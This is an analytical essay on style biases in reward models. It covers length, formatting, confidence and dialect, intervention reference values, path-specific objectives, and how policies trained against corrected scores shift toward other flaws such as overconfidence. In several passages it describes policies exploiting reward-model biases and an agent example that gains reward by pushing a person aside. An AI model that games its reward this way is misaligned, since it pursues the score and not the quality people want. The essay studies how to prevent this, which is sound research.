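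Selecting neurons by their effect on the score would be better. A researcher could add filler to a response and swap activations between the two versions. If restoring a group of neurons to their original values removes most of the change in score, that group carries the effect of the filler. The same neurons may also respond to useful content, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with pairs in which one response makes an extra point.

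### Medians that never occur together

Holding each neuron at its own median can create a combination of activations that no response produces. Suppose three neurons detect short, medium and long responses respectively, and each is active for a third of all responses. Each neuron is inactive two thirds of the time, so all three medians are zero. Holding all three at zero represents a response that is not short, medium or long.

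In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point for replacing some coordinates of a network's internal state while keeping the others. For example, if the natural states fill a disk, combining one point's first coordinate with another point's second can give a point outside the disk. With enough replacements, this is certain to happen for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

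Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then look right for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. A fall in length bias after holding some neurons at a fixed value is therefore weak evidence that those neurons normally cause the bias.

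### Zero, mean or resampled activations

Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they disable part of a network to see what it does (ablation). They can set the part's activation to zero, to its mean over a dataset, or to its value on another input (resampling).

Zero is the simplest choice, but it may not be neutral. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal, whereas the mean is a reasonable guess at an unknown value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero removes both a component's average contribution and its variation between inputs, while the mean removes only the variation. In a reward model, the average contribution is the same for both responses, so removing it doesn't change their ranking if the score is additive, but it can if the component interacts with content.

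Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion (losing information about the input) and spoofing (inserting false information). To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the network's outputs least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to name the person receiving something. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. All of these replacements remove the same information, so most of the damage from the other three methods came from spoofing.

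These results favor the mean over zero, but not in every network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that holding units at zero did significantly less damage than holding them at their mean in image classifiers. This might be because a unit that is inactive for most images has a mean that few images produce. Shinoda and colleagues' finding that medians beat zero may not hold for other reward models either.

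The choice can also change what researchers conclude. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well the effect of disabling single components identified backups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 when disabling components meant setting them to zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero for its main experiments and repeats them with the mean as a check, which seems a sensible minimum for work on reward models too.

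Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with a mean or a resampled value removes what varies across the dataset the value comes from and keeps what is constant. Setting blocked features to their medians across all of RewardBench therefore removes differences between code, chat and math along with differences in style. Using values from other responses to the same prompt would keep whatever the prompt determines.

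Resampling is also a more demanding test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a standard under which a component counts as irrelevant only if replacing its current value with any other value it normally takes does no harm. This was much harder to satisfy than a standard that tests only the mean, so the paper used the mean. For a reward model, the stricter test would replace the style neurons' activations with those from many different responses and check that the better answer still scores higher. A ranking that holds only at the median may depend on the reference value, as it did for the proof and the rule.

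However, a better value can't make up for choosing the wrong components. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether the parts of a network that supposedly perform a task also reproduce the network's mistakes. On the recipient-naming task, large gaps between those parts and the full network remained even when everything else was held at the best constant values.

For reward models, the most defensible option seems to be taking all the style neurons' values from one real response to the same prompt, inserting them into both runs, and averaging the score difference over many such responses. The inserted values would have occurred together, although they could still conflict with the rest of the network. This would also match the random draw in the earlier table, provided someone has first shown that the neurons carry style and not content.

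## What if a style feature is both a bias and a merit?

Even a well-chosen reference value for length can remove credit for something readers wanted, such as an example that took two more sentences. Lists, a confident tone and a particular dialect raise the same problem, because a writer may have good reasons to use them even though they can also bias raters.

### Four features and their routes

The table gives one permitted and one forbidden route for each of four features. These labels are proposals, and a designer could dispute any of them.

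| Feature | Permitted route | Forbidden route |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words → points the reader needed → score | More words → impression of thoroughness → score |
| Formatting | List → steps that are easier to follow → score | List → impression of effort → score |
| Expressed confidence | Confidence that matches the evidence → reader knows how far to rely on the answer → score | Confident tone → rater overlooks errors → score |
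| Dialect or register | Dialect → fit with the request → score | Dialect → assumed social group → score |

Length has the same routes as in the earlier padding example. Formatting is similar, but both of its routes pass through the reader's mind, and preference data record neither. A researcher could measure the permitted route by timing readers or asking them afterward what the fourth step was.

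There is experimental evidence that the forbidden route exists for confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either assertively or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers then checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers underestimated the error rate overall, and by more when the answers were assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

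Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with other crowdworkers' quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since raters may also perceive a good answer as more assertive.

Dialect is the closest of the four to the original fairness problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models handle matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American Language, and they frequently gave those texts lower scores. They also steered conversations toward mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language, which a preference for matching the user's dialect can't explain.

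*The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds that every reward model it tested preferred one dialect on some tasks and the other dialect on others, so subtracting a fixed dialect correction would make some of the gaps larger. Individual words can't account for the bias. When the researchers scored word fragments in isolation, those found only in the dialect texts scored an average of 0.55 higher than those found only in the standard texts.

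That paper treats any difference in score between two texts with the same meaning as a bias, so it also rules out the permitted route. A designer who permits fit can separate the two routes by comparing the same pair of replies under two prompts. Suppose matching the prompt's dialect adds $f$ to a reply's score, and the reward model deducts $g$ from any reply in African American Language. That reply's lead over its mainstream version is $f - g$ when the prompt is in African American Language and $-f - g$ when the prompt is in mainstream English. If the leads are 0.2 and −0.8, then $f$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 0.3. This test doesn't come from either paper. It assumes that a match adds the same amount in both dialects and that the two replies have the same content.

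### Why one label per feature is too few

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once we know the prompt and the other listed features. They call all other features relevant.

Length is relevant because it has a direct path to the true reward. But its indirect effects include one through verbosity compensation, a model's tendency to write more when it is unsure. An answer may therefore be long because the model knew a lot or because it knew very little, and classifying length as "relevant" doesn't distinguish between the two.

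A single label for length misstates the value of useful words, whether that label is "relevant" or "spurious". Suppose every 100 useful words add 0.7 to the true reward, filler adds nothing, and the amounts of useful text and filler vary independently with equal variance. The best linear prediction of the true reward from total length then adds 0.35 per 100 words. A designer who labels length relevant and uses this prediction gives useful words half their true value and gives filler the same credit. Labeling length spurious removes the credit for both.

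Lamparth and colleagues explain that splitting length statistically, into a part that tracks the true reward and a remainder, doesn't generally give the same result as splitting it causally. For example, if knowledgeable writers also tend to pad their answers, the amount of padding will track the true reward, and the statistical split will count some of it as merit.

The label also affects which side effects they find. When they check whether correcting one bias has increased another, they count only shifts toward features labeled spurious. If a correction for flattery led a model to pad its answers, they would not count the padding, because length is labeled relevant. They acknowledge that their classification misses some side effects for this reason.

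Confidence causes a different problem, because its value depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose the true reward includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to the reward of a correct answer and subtracts 0.45 from that of a wrong one. If 75% of answers are correct, the average change is zero. A designer whose list of features didn't include correctness would then label confidence spurious, even though it changes the reward of every answer. Forcing the score to ignore confidence would remove the reward for expressing honest doubt as well as the reward for overconfidence.

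### What blocking the whole feature costs

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark that lets us estimate part of this cost. For each prompt they collected a correct response and an incorrect one, then produced three versions of each: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. (For safety prompts, "correct" means refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one.)

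This gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in the three easy comparisons, the same style in the three normal ones, and a less elaborate style in the three hard ones. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model that relies on length or Markdown does well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

One prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. The top model in the 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons and 46.6% of hard ones, but only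 28.4% of hard math comparisons.

Shinoda and colleagues' results on RM-Bench show what two length corrections do to these figures:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% | 71.33% |
| FsfairX, fixed deduction for length | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% | 73.02% |
| FsfairX, regression on length | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% | 71.28% |
| GRM | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% | 67.95% |
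| GRM, fixed deduction for length | 84.00% | 71.56% | 51.25% | 68.94% |
| GRM, regression on length | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% | 68.89% |

A score that ignored style should be about equally accurate in all three columns. The regression nearly achieves this for GRM but goes too far for FsfairX. It lowers FsfairX's easy accuracy to 60%, whereas ignoring style would have lowered it only to about 75%.

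The overall figures hide the loss of accuracy on easy comparisons because RM-Bench has as many hard comparisons as easy ones. If we leave out the normal comparisons, we can calculate from the table that the original FsfairX is more accurate than the regression-corrected version whenever more than 51% of the pairs are easy. For GRM the threshold is 55%. In the data that RRM started from, the chosen response was longer in about 60% of pairs. If 60% of pairs were easy, the regression would lower FsfairX's accuracy from 73.0% to 67.8% and GRM's from 70.3% to 68.5%.

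A designer might still accept that loss, since a policy can learn to produce the style without the correctness. But RM-Bench can't measure the other loss, of credit for content that needed the extra words. Every comparison includes an incorrect response, so the benchmark never tests whether a reward model can identify the more complete of two correct answers. In the chat category, the correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one. A reward model that gave no credit for the additional 311 tokens could get a perfect score on RM-Bench and still evaluate explanations poorly.

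### Measuring what lies between length and score

Instead of blocking length, a designer could measure the variable that makes length valuable and let the score depend on that. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* takes a step in this direction by dividing the quality of a response into two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $z$ is the response. $D$ is desirability, which the researchers define as independent of length. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the response. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is higher when the response is harder to predict from the instruction.

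To test the division, the researchers had GPT-4 write responses that varied in either desirability or information mass while the other stayed roughly constant. A GPT-4 judge then compared them with GPT-4's ordinary responses. Ordinary responses repeated three times had the same information mass as the originals but lost more often than they won. Responses filled with unrelated details also lost, though they had about as much information mass as ordinary ones. When the researchers asked for more or less detail without restricting desirability, ordinary responses lost to the detailed ones and beat the concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly by adding information.

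This supports the permitted route from length, but information mass differs from coverage. An invented fact can be harder to predict than a true one, so a false answer could have more information mass than an accurate one. The sum also counts information equally in right and wrong answers, although extra detail may make a wrong answer more misleading. A designer who used this measure as the mediator would need to count only true and relevant information. Even then, if the count were imprecise, length would still be useful to the reward model, as it was with the noisy measure of quality earlier.

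The paper's results also suggest that controlling for length can remove deserved credit. The researchers wrote a prompt asking GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical, and compared the results with its ordinary answers:

| Comparison for the improved prompt | GPT-4 judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win rate | 70.16% | 66.70% |
| Win rate against answers of similar length | 57.81% | 58.88% |
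| Length-controlled win rate (regression) | 49.37% | – |

Against answers of similar length, the improved prompt still scored 8 or 9 points above an even split. The regression removed that whole lead. The first two rows use different reference answers, so we can't subtract one from the other to get the effect of length. But the same judge preferred the improved answers when lengths were roughly equal, which is the situation the regression is meant to estimate.

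The researchers also had ten reward models score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed responses. All ten gave the detailed responses the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The researchers call this length bias, but they also say the detailed responses contain more information, so some of the increase in score may be deserved.

### Splitting the feature into parts

If the mediator is hard to measure, a designer can try to split the feature into parts and label each part separately. For example, length could be split into words that make a point and words that don't, and formatting into lists of steps and decorative bold text.

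This works only if each part is wholly permitted or wholly forbidden and the parts can vary separately. Lamparth and colleagues call a version of the second condition feature realizability and describe it as fragile for text. For example, two responses with the same number of exclamation marks can differ in length, but a very short response has no room for many. Length limits any feature that counts items in a response in the same way.

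RM-Bench uses three versions of each response to try to separate length from formatting, which is hard to do. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content, and the correct responses shrank on average from 385 tokens to 172 in the safety category and from 720 to 500 in math. Headings and asterisks seem unlikely to make up more than half of a response, so GPT-4o probably removed some content too. If so, the difference in score between the versions with and without Markdown combines the effects of formatting, length and missing content.

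Words that express confidence can't be sorted into good and bad, because "certainly" can be appropriate in one answer and misleading in another. A designer could instead replace the confidence feature with the gap between stated confidence and correctness, as in the squared penalty above. This requires a correctness label for each answer, which is easy to get for arithmetic and much harder for legal or medical advice.

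### Letting permission depend on the prompt

Readers often want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, therefore let the weight on length vary with the prompt. Their reward model, ALBM, computes

$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

where $q$ is a quality score trained to have no correlation with length, $\ell$ is a length score trained to correlate with it, and $p$ is a weight that the model predicts from the prompt alone. A request to "explain to me like I'm five" might get a large weight, and a question about what makes garlic spicy might get a small one.

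Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. They compared ALBM with an ordinary reward model and two corrections that apply equally to all prompts. One balances the training data by length, and the other, ODIN, discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the preferred answer is shorter | Errors on the remaining pairs |
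|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors in the last column, where raters mostly preferred the longer answer. ALBM increased them by less and was slightly more accurate overall. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained with ALBM won 37% and lost 28% of its comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Its answers were also shorter on average (228 tokens versus 261). Both policies trained with the uniform corrections lost more comparisons than they won.

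With two other base models, however, ALBM was less accurate than the ordinary reward model, by 1.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.3 points for Vicuna 13B. It still did better than both uniform corrections with each model.

A bigger concern is that Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the third column "length-neutral" and those in the fourth "length-sensitive", which suggests that the prompts differ. They assigned each pair by whether the chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one, so the same prompt could fall into either group. The table therefore shows that ALBM balances two kinds of error better, but not that it identifies which questions deserve long answers.

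ALBM learns $p$ from raters' choices, so it learns how strongly raters favor length on each kind of prompt. That preference may be a bias. If raters can't check legal advice and so trust the longest answer, ALBM will give length a large weight on legal questions. Bu and colleagues report that ALBM's reliance on length follows the pattern of human ratings across four online forums, including one about legal advice. This is good evidence that ALBM has learned what those raters prefer, but it doesn't show whether their preference is legitimate.

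A weight that depends only on the prompt also treats all responses to that prompt alike. Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions, and one answer has ten sentences of instructions while another has six sentences of instructions and four of filler. Both get the same credit for length. The quality score could still separate them, but its training discourages it from rewarding anything that correlates with length, including the number of useful instructions. A prompt-dependent weight therefore solves the problem only when the extra length in responses to a prompt is nearly all useful or nearly all padding.

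### Asking raters separate questions

The designer could also ask raters directly whether an answer is correct, whether it covers enough and whether it is too long. This assumes that raters can judge each property without letting the others influence them.

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers have trouble judging one kind of error separately from others. One group checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevant content, while another group rated overall quality. Some of the outputs had been written for a different prompt. This made them irrelevant, but should not have made them more likely to contain factual errors or contradict themselves. Crowdworkers nevertheless marked both of these errors more often in those outputs. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and judge the details to fit it.

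Better instructions and training should help, as they suggest, but using separate groups won't be enough. The people who missed factual errors in assertive answers were already a separate group from those who rated overall quality, but they still saw the assertive tone. It would be better to give fact-checkers a plain list of the answer's claims. Someone has to write that list without changing "may" to "will", which is the rewriting problem from earlier, but errors are easier to spot in a short list than in a full rewrite.

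Labeling features separately doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score them separately either. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives each response separate scores for correctness and verbosity. On safety prompts, correct responses had clearly higher correctness scores than incorrect ones. In math and code, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily, so discarding the verbosity score would still have left a poor measure of correctness.

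### Who decides which routes are permitted?

When a developer collects overall preferences and trains on them, the raters decide by default how much each feature counts. Hosking and colleagues let the quality raters use whatever criteria they thought important, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most and factual errors much less, an ordering few developers would choose on purpose. Factual errors probably had a smaller effect because finding them takes more work.

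User preferences should count most for length, formatting and register, because users know what they need and can ask for it. They are a weaker guide to how confident a response should sound, because the forbidden route works only when the reader doesn't notice it. Someone who prefers a confident answer because its tone hid an error would presumably change their mind on learning this, while someone who prefers a list because it is easier to follow would not. One reasonable way to sort the routes in the table is to ask whether the preference would survive an explanation of its cause, though no paper discussed here tests this.

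Annotation guidelines let developers tell raters which routes to ignore. But raters may disagree about what counts as merit even when they follow the same guidelines. In a study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated the same responses using the same criteria. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to interviews, the differences came from incompatible clinical approaches rather than carelessness. Averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

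Whether a trait counts as a merit also depends on the raters. Lamparth and colleagues describe a comparison by Findeis and colleagues of two public datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. A rule of preferring neutrality to information predicted 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Guessing would give 50%, so the trait counted as a merit in PRISM and a fault in Chatbot Arena. A developer who chooses one dataset over the other is therefore also deciding which routes to permit, probably without noticing.

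Developers should keep the final decision about routes that harm people whom the raters don't represent. Mire and colleagues name unrepresentative sampling as one way bias enters preference data. If most raters look down on a dialect, they will vote to permit the route through social group, and collecting more votes from the same people won't change that. Speakers of the dialect can also judge better when a reply in it fits well and when it sounds like mockery.

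A reward model with separate scores could split these decisions between the developer and users. The developer would fix the weight on social group at zero and reward confidence only when it matches accuracy, while users would set their own weights for detail and formatting. This works only if each score measures what it is named for, and Nemotron's correctness score did not do that reliably in math and code.

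## Does the rule hold up when a policy is trained against the score?

A score that looks sound on existing responses can still fail in training. The policy writes new responses, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common, including any that score well for a reason the designer overlooked. The closest published precedent for training a policy against a path rule comes from research on agents rather than reward models.

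### Removing the incentive to use a variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider systems such as content recommenders, which can get more clicks by making their users' tastes more predictable. A better reward function is hard to write because someone would have to specify which tastes users ought to have. They call a variable like this delicate, meaning that it is hard to reward correctly and that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

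Their solution is to reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$U\big(a,\, Z(\bar{a})\big)$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z(\bar{a})$ is the value the delicate variable would have had under a default action $\bar{a}$. This is a nested counterfactual like the ones in path-specific fairness.

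In one example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the calculation starts from the person's current position.

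An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a causal path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. The path-specific objective cuts every path from the action to the delicate variable, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive. But the agent can still change the variable as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm.

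Their simulated recommender shows why this condition is needed. Users became more interested in whatever they were shown, and the objective treated their preferences as delicate. The objective slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. An accurate recommender keeps showing people topics they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not the recommender gains from it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

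### What carries over to a language model

When a language model is trained on single responses, its writing choices are the action, and padding can be the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't identify path-specific effects over several steps, because the situation after the first action becomes a recanting witness. Training on single responses avoids this problem, but training on whole conversations would bring it back, since an early reply can change what the user believes.

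We can also work out what side effects would look like. If training subtracts a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy gives each response $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

where $S$ is the score. Suppose two responses differ only in padding and have the same permitted-path score. Training then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Among responses that make the same points, the policy pads exactly as much as it did before.

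Average padding can still rise, even though the score doesn't reward it, if responses that make more points also contain more padding. Suppose the starting model makes 3 points half the time, with one sentence of padding, and 4 points the other half, with two. If each point adds 2.5 to the score and $\beta$ is 1, training raises the share of 4-point responses from 50% to 92%, and average padding rises from 1.5 to 1.92 sentences. A little extra padding is probably harmless, but the same side effect would be more worrying if the feature were agreement with mistaken users.

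The formula also shows that blocking the path from padding won't make the starting model more concise, so a designer who wants shorter answers has to reward brevity separately.

Farquhar and colleagues require that the default not depend on the agent's action or on the policy being trained. For a reward model, this means taking reference lengths from a frozen copy of the starting model. If the lengths came from the policy's latest responses, the policy could write longer responses and so raise the length at which they are scored.

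All of this assumes the corrected score no longer depends on padding at all. Any dependence the correction misses still gives the policy an incentive to pad.

### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a designer corrects a reward model for one bias and then trains a policy against it. They call it reward bias substitution when the correction shifts the policy toward other unwanted features instead of ending the exploitation. To classify a correction, they compare a policy trained against the original score with one trained against the corrected score, and check for changes in the average true reward and in the average level of any unwanted feature other than the one targeted.

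| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a separate label for corrections whose outcome depends on which responses the designer used to fit them.

Their first theorem shows that no test on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in a benchmark, can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set.

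The proof uses a simple example in which only the starting model varies. Call the three features length, confidence and content. The true reward is content alone, the reward model adds up all three, and the correction subtracts length exactly. The features are uncorrelated in the test set, but they can be correlated in the starting model's responses. With $\beta$ equal to 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

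| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with content | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, longer responses tend to have more content, so rewarding length also increased content. Removing the reward for length removes that benefit.

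The labels can be misleading, as in the third row. Confidence is an unwanted feature here and it falls, but the outcome still counts as harmful substitution because the definition includes changes in either direction.

The example is awkward for path rules because its correction perfectly removes the direct path from length to score and changes nothing else. Correctly blocking one forbidden path therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

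However, some of the apparent harm comes from comparing the policies at the same value of $\beta$. Suppose the reward model leaves out confidence, so the original score is length plus content and the corrected score is the true reward. With the starting model in the last row, correcting the score still lowers average content from 1.5 to 1. The corrected score varies less between responses, so at the same $\beta$ the penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If both policies drift equally far, as measured by the penalty, average content is 1.73 with the corrected score and 1.5 with the original. This comparison isn't in the paper, but it follows from its formulas. Lamparth and colleagues do recommend reporting how much the scores vary before and after a correction, because doubling every score changes the trained policy but not the ranking accuracy.

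No score can produce a higher average true reward for a given amount of drift than the true reward itself. This guarantee would extend to a path-specific score that matched the true reward, but not to one that blocks only some of the forbidden paths.

The second theorem shows that the tester can tell the outcomes apart if they also have responses from both trained policies and know their true rewards and which features are unwanted. This is nearly true by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure, and the tester still needs a stand-in for the true reward.

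Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks of fixed pairs still helps to predict how a policy will turn out, but it can't guarantee the result. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 with results after reinforcement learning.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

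Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a recent Skywork reward model. They used the GRPO algorithm, which generated four responses to each prompt and made those that scored above the group's average more probable. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens, and trained four policies at each setting.

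They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For TriviaQA, the policies also stated how likely their answers were to be correct.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
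| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, the policies wrote shorter responses and were wrong more often on TriviaQA, yet they expressed slightly more confidence. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with the score for this falling from 0.72 to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Policies trained without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the starting model, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general. There was no significant change in how often the policies abandoned their answers when a user objected.

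Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with pressure moving from length to confidence. The loss of accuracy is significant, although the 95% interval for the larger penalty is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The evidence that pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from additional wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't test whether the reward model favored confident answers more strongly among the trained policies' responses, though they suggest a regression that would check this. The penalty may simply have made the answers worse while slightly raising confidence, which would also count as harmful substitution under their definitions.

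The larger penalty was also stronger than needed to cancel the growth in length. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap during training may have limited the increase. The smaller penalty brought length back to 188 tokens, close to where it started, with changes in accuracy and confidence that were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed responses well below their original length.

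### Would a path-specific score have avoided the damage?

The penalty subtracted the same amount for every token, whether it belonged to filler, a fact or an honest expression of doubt. At the higher setting, it subtracted 0.64 points for an eight-token hedge and 2 points for a fact that took 25 tokens to explain. Including that fact therefore raised the score only if the reward model added more than 2 points for it.

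A score that blocked only padding would not penalize facts or justified hedges, provided the designer counted a justified hedge as content. If two responses differ only in such a hedge or fact, blocking padding leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. By the formula above, their relative probability after training would be the same as with no correction, and training with no correction did no measurable harm here. A correct padding rule would therefore probably have avoided the pressure to drop facts and hedges.

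This argument describes a fully optimized policy, but these runs stopped after 600 steps. A padding rule leaves the reward model's other biases in place. Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, and longer training might have led the policy to exploit that preference even without a length penalty. To prevent this, the designer would also have to block the path from a confident tone to overlooked errors.

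Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question. It would involve training policies from the same starting model with either no correction, a flat length penalty or a padding-only correction, then comparing their accuracy and confidence after equal amounts of drift.

### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections, Huang and colleagues' regression and Fein and colleagues' probe. They used each of five reward models to select the best of 64 responses to every prompt, with and without the corrections.

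On general prompts, the regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the prompts were pooled. Within individual prompts, where the selection takes place, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The four newer reward models still had a length bias after the regression. They gave higher scores to shorter responses on general prompts and to longer solutions on math problems.

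The corrections had mixed effects on the selected responses, judged by the length-adjusted win rate of each corrected model's choices against the original model's. The regression did better than no correction for two reward models, worse for two, and about the same for one, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. The probe did better for four, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%, but won only 46.2% of the time for the other, which slightly preferred shorter responses before the correction. On math problems, the regression lowered that model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

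Most of these differences are small. The retests also didn't measure confidence or other unwanted features in the selected responses, so we can't tell whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution.

A survey of 30 published works in the same paper found that none reported enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these, Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues, comes from the retests. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't measure enough of the features that might have become worse. The twelve include RRM and Crome, the two methods that train on responses placed under unrelated prompts. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's responses were.

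Several of the twelve corrections produced large improvements, which might justify a small shift in some other feature. But these papers don't show whether the corrections made a policy overconfident.

### Effects that change during training

A designer also has to estimate path-specific effects on some set of responses, and training can make those estimates wrong. The earlier judge's score, for example, has a term that multiplies useful points by length. An extra sentence of padding adds 0.5 plus 0.1 for each useful point, which is 0.8 in a response with 3 useful points and 0.9 in a response with 4. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the average is 0.85, and a designer might deduct that amount for every sentence of padding.

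Suppose the policy then learns to make 8 points. Each sentence of padding then adds 1.3 to the score, so 0.45 remains after the deduction, and the policy again gains by padding. The estimate was correct on average for the original responses, but training changed the responses the policy writes.

Calculating the permitted-path score separately for each response would avoid this error, but the original data contain no 8-point responses, so positivity fails. The designer would need to collect new comparisons as training proceeds and re-estimate the effects.

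There is evidence of a similar change in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a score for every response. Lamparth and colleagues report that Park and colleagues found this score correlated only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on responses the trained policy wrote. Adding a length penalty shortened the responses, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implied score in 11 of 12 settings.

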